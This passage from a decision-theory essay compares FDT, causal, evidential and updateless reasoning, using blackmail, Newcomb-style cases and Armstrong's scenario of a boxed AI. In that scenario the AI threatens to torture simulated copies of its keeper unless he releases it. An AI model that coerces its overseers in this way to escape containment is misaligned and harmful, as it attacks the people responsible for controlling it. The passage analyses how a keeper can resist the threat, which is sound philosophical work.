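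Yudkowsky and Soares argue that FDT agents end up with more utility. Schwarz replies that among people who actually face a blackmailer, those who pay do better, and among people who see a full transparent box, those who take everything do better. FDT agents do better overall only if you also count how often each kind of person gets into each situation. It makes sense for an engineer to count that when designing an agent to do well over its lifetime, but Schwarz doesn't think it determines which choice is rational.

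Even the engineer might have to choose something other than FDT if somebody was determined to punish agents who used it. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) describes a scenario in which "mind police" destroy any agent that reasons according to a particular decision theory. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that no theory does best everywhere. They claim only that FDT does at least as well as its rivals in "fair" problems, where the outcome depends on what the agent does and not on how she decides.

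They haven't managed to define fairness precisely. If someone punishes anybody who acts as a copy of Fiona would, he is judging only their acts, yet Fiona always loses. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) makes the wider complaint that authors often claim one decision theory outperforms another without defining good performance, so their claims may be little more than opinion.

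Schwarz has another case in which FDT seems to make people worse off. A man is deciding whether to have children, and he is sure they would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended having no children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. So FDT recommends that he have children. A causal decision theorist in his position would stay childless and have a better life.

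The commenter artifax replied that if the predictions are perfect, the situations in which FDT agents do worse can't arise, and if they are imperfect, those situations are rarer than the ones in which FDT agents do better. artifax added that each unhappy father had children because his own father had faced the same choice, and that such a chain has to start somewhere. Schwarz answered that he had meant imperfect predictions. He thought a somewhat better test of a decision theory is how well it does across a wide range of problems, no matter how the agent got into them. In the case of the fathers, he couldn't see even a statistical sense in which FDT agents did better.

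### Is the keeper the one the AI is testing?

Another reply to Schwarz comes from dxu. Schwarz assumes that the "you" in his story is really being blackmailed, but dxu says the story might instead describe a hypothetical version of you, which the blackmailer imagines to predict what you would do. If you would refuse, dxu argues that this hypothetical version is probably the only one who faces the blackmail. Schwarz answers that he is sure he is real, and that nothing he does could make him merely hypothetical.

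Schwarz seems to have the stronger argument about ordinary blackmail. Someone reading a blackmail letter has little reason to think he exists only in the blackmailer's imagination. But Dave can't be so confident, because the AI might be testing its threat on a copy of him. If he is that copy and refuses, the AI may never try the threat on the original.

A causal decision theorist can use this argument too, because the copy's refusal causes the AI to drop its plan. Cooper and colleagues asked when causal decision theory, together with suitable beliefs about who one is, allows the policy that was best in advance. It always does if nothing depends on the agent's policy except through exact copies of her. They extended the result to many cases where nobody is simulating her.

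In one of their examples, Dorothea plays the prisoner's dilemma against her twin, Theodora, who thinks much as she does but is more indecisive. Theodora has to choose twice and takes a drug that makes her forget. Dorothea can represent each of Theodora's choices as if Theodora ran three simulations of Dorothea and copied the majority's choice five times out of six. That makes six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, so Dorothea's credence that she is the real one is 1/7. With that credence, causal decision theory allows the policy that was best in advance.

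The method requires the other party's behaviour to vary smoothly with the agent's. It can fail if the behaviour jumps, and Cooper and colleagues say that in some such cases no reasonable theory of self-locating beliefs would always work. A cautious blackmailer may well behave like this. For example, the AI might threaten a keeper who would give in 90% of the time but not one who would give in 89% of the time. An updateless agent can still compare those two policies directly.

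As in Newcomb's problem, the argument also has no force for a selfish copy, who doesn't care what happens to the original.

### What if the function had returned something else?

An FDT agent compares refusing with releasing the AI by supposing that her decision function returns one answer, then the other. But a function returns only one output for a given input, so one of these suppositions is mathematically impossible, like supposing that 6,288 and 1,048 don't add up to 7,336. Yudkowsky and Soares say nobody has a satisfactory account of how to reason from impossible suppositions. They think working out which things depend on a function's output may be the largest open problem for their theory.

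Schwarz doubts that the problem of reasoning from an impossible supposition has a solution. When mathematicians suppose something false in order to refute it, they accept whatever follows, including contradictions. If Fiona reasoned that way, she could conclude that if her function returned "refuse", the blackmailer both would and wouldn't leave her alone. Schwarz suggests supposing something possible instead, such as "I am the kind of agent who refuses in this situation".

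The calculation for the keeper avoids the problem only by assuming values for *a* and *b*. A real keeper would have to estimate them, which requires deciding how closely the AI's model must resemble him to count as computing the same function. Perhaps no two brains ever compute exactly the same function, so if only an exact match counts, he may learn nothing from his choice about what the AI predicted.

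*When to take one box, when to take two* (2026), which defends causal decision theory, proposes arguing about a simpler case than Newcomb's problem. Suppose the lesion that causes cancer changes the rule people use to make decisions, instead of their desire to smoke. The paper argues that an FDT agent should still smoke, because what other people with the same rule decide makes no difference to her health. Anyone who agrees, but would take only one box in Newcomb's problem, has to say where between the two cases the answer changes.

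### Copies that suffer whatever they say

An evidential decision theorist also treats the thousand keepers' choices as linked, because his own refusal is strong evidence that the others refuse. If he counts everyone, he releases the AI, accepting a loss of 5,000 to avoid one of 9,990. He doesn't consider what the AI would have done if he had been someone who refuses.

An updateless agent differs more sharply from a causal decision theorist in a variant that a commenter added under Armstrong's post. The AI will create simulated copies only if the original refuses, and it will torture them whatever they answer, so a copy can't save himself.

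Suppose the keeper is selfish and would be worse off by 5 if he freed the AI. If he is a causal decision theorist, he refuses, because refusing does him no harm if he is the original, and the AI will torture him anyway if he is a copy.

An evidential decision theorist treats his answer as evidence about whether he is a copy. If he refuses, the original must have refused too, because he is either the original or a copy that exists only because the original refused. There are then 999 copies, and he is 99.9% likely to be one of those awaiting torture, an expected loss of 9.99. If he releases the AI, and his copies would always answer as he does, then no copies exist and he is the original, who loses only 5. He therefore releases the AI, because that answer indicates the smaller loss.

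The commenter points out that the simulated people needn't resemble the keeper. They could be Ewoks or Smurfs, so the AI wouldn't need to scan anybody's brain. Refusing would still show that the original had refused. An FDT agent would find this version easier to resist, because a simulated Ewok and a human keeper don't compute the same function, so the Ewok's answer has no bearing on what the human does.

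The same reasoning seems to let people choose pleasant pasts. Suppose you build a computer that will simulate a huge number of people, each deciding whether to switch on a computer like yours. If you switch it on, you are almost certainly one of them. So you program it to give each of them a billion dollars five minutes later, or a ten-thousand-year afterlife, and then switch it on. An evidential decision theorist could expect to get rich this way, although switching on the computer does nothing for the person who is really outside it.

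*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) shows how someone could exploit an agent that reasons like this. An AI trades on the stock market and thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher, who can predict the AI perfectly, finds out whether there is a scandal. She sends the AI a message asking for $100 million in only two cases: there is no scandal and the AI will pay, or there is a scandal and it won't. She explains this rule in the message.

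When the message arrives, paying would be proof that there is no scandal, so the AI pays if it follows evidential decision theory. Its payment does nothing to prevent a scandal. With a policy of paying, its expected loss in millions is

0.996 × 100 + 0.004 × 150 = 100.2,

and with a policy of refusing, it is only 0.004 × 150 = 0.6.

The trouble here comes from updating on the message. *Achilles Heels* notes that every updating decision theory has an updateless version. An evidential decision theorist who chose his policy before any message arrived would do the calculation above and refuse.

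### Whose losses does the policy count?

An updateless keeper still needs a utility function to compare policies. The figure of 9,990 comes from a utility function in which a copy's pain counts in full. The table shows the results for other weights.

| What counts for the keeper | Expected loss if his policy is to refuse | Expected loss if his policy is to release the AI | When he should refuse |
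|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, simulated or not | 9,990*b* | 5,000*a* | If *b*/*a* is below about 0.5 |
| Everyone, but simulated losses count for a thousandth | 9.99*b* | 5,000*a* | If *b*/*a* is below about 500 |
| Only base reality | 0 | 5,000*a* | Whenever *a* is above 0 |

The keeper has to know how well the AI predicts and whether it has committed itself if everyone counts, but not if only base reality does. The comparison with prime-numbered minutes is unfair because the weight he gives to simulations determines how much his refusal has to deter.

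Schwarz would rather change what agents want than their decision theory. If a blackmailer's victim is so proud that he would prefer ruin to paying, causal decision theory tells him to refuse, and blackmailers who know this will leave him alone. If twins in a prisoner's dilemma each care about the other's sentence as much as their own, causal decision theory tells them to cooperate. Schwarz thinks that someone who wanted to build a successful agent for a world like ours should build a causal decision theorist who cares what happens to others.

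Pride would give the boxed AI's keeper some protection. Suppose he would lose P in wounded pride by giving in, whether he is the original or a copy. However many copies there are, his expected loss is less than 10 if he refuses and more than P if he releases the AI, so he should refuse if P is at least 10. But if the AI doubled the torture, he would need up to twice as much pride. Domain restriction would protect him against worse torture as well as more copies.

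A selfish keeper has a further difficulty, because his utility depends on which person he turns out to be, and he has to choose his policy before he knows that. He might decide that "me" refers to the man who existed before the AI copied anybody. The copies' torture then does not lower his utility, so he adopts a policy of refusing. But each copy is supposed to follow this policy too, and accept a thousand years of torture to benefit someone whom the copy regards as another person.

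Or he might count everyone who will remember having been him, and either add up their losses or average them. In Armstrong's wording, the AI makes copies only if the original refuses. Suppose a freed AI would cost the original 5,000 personally. If the keeper adds up the losses, he compares 9,990*b* with 5,000*a*, as before. If he averages them, refusing has an expected loss of only 9.99*b*, because the pain is averaged over 1,000 people. Releasing still has an expected loss of 5,000*a*, because only one person bears it. He would then refuse even if the AI threatened refusers and yielders equally often, whereas adding up the losses would make him give in. Updateless decision theory does not settle which of these a selfish person ought to mean by "me".
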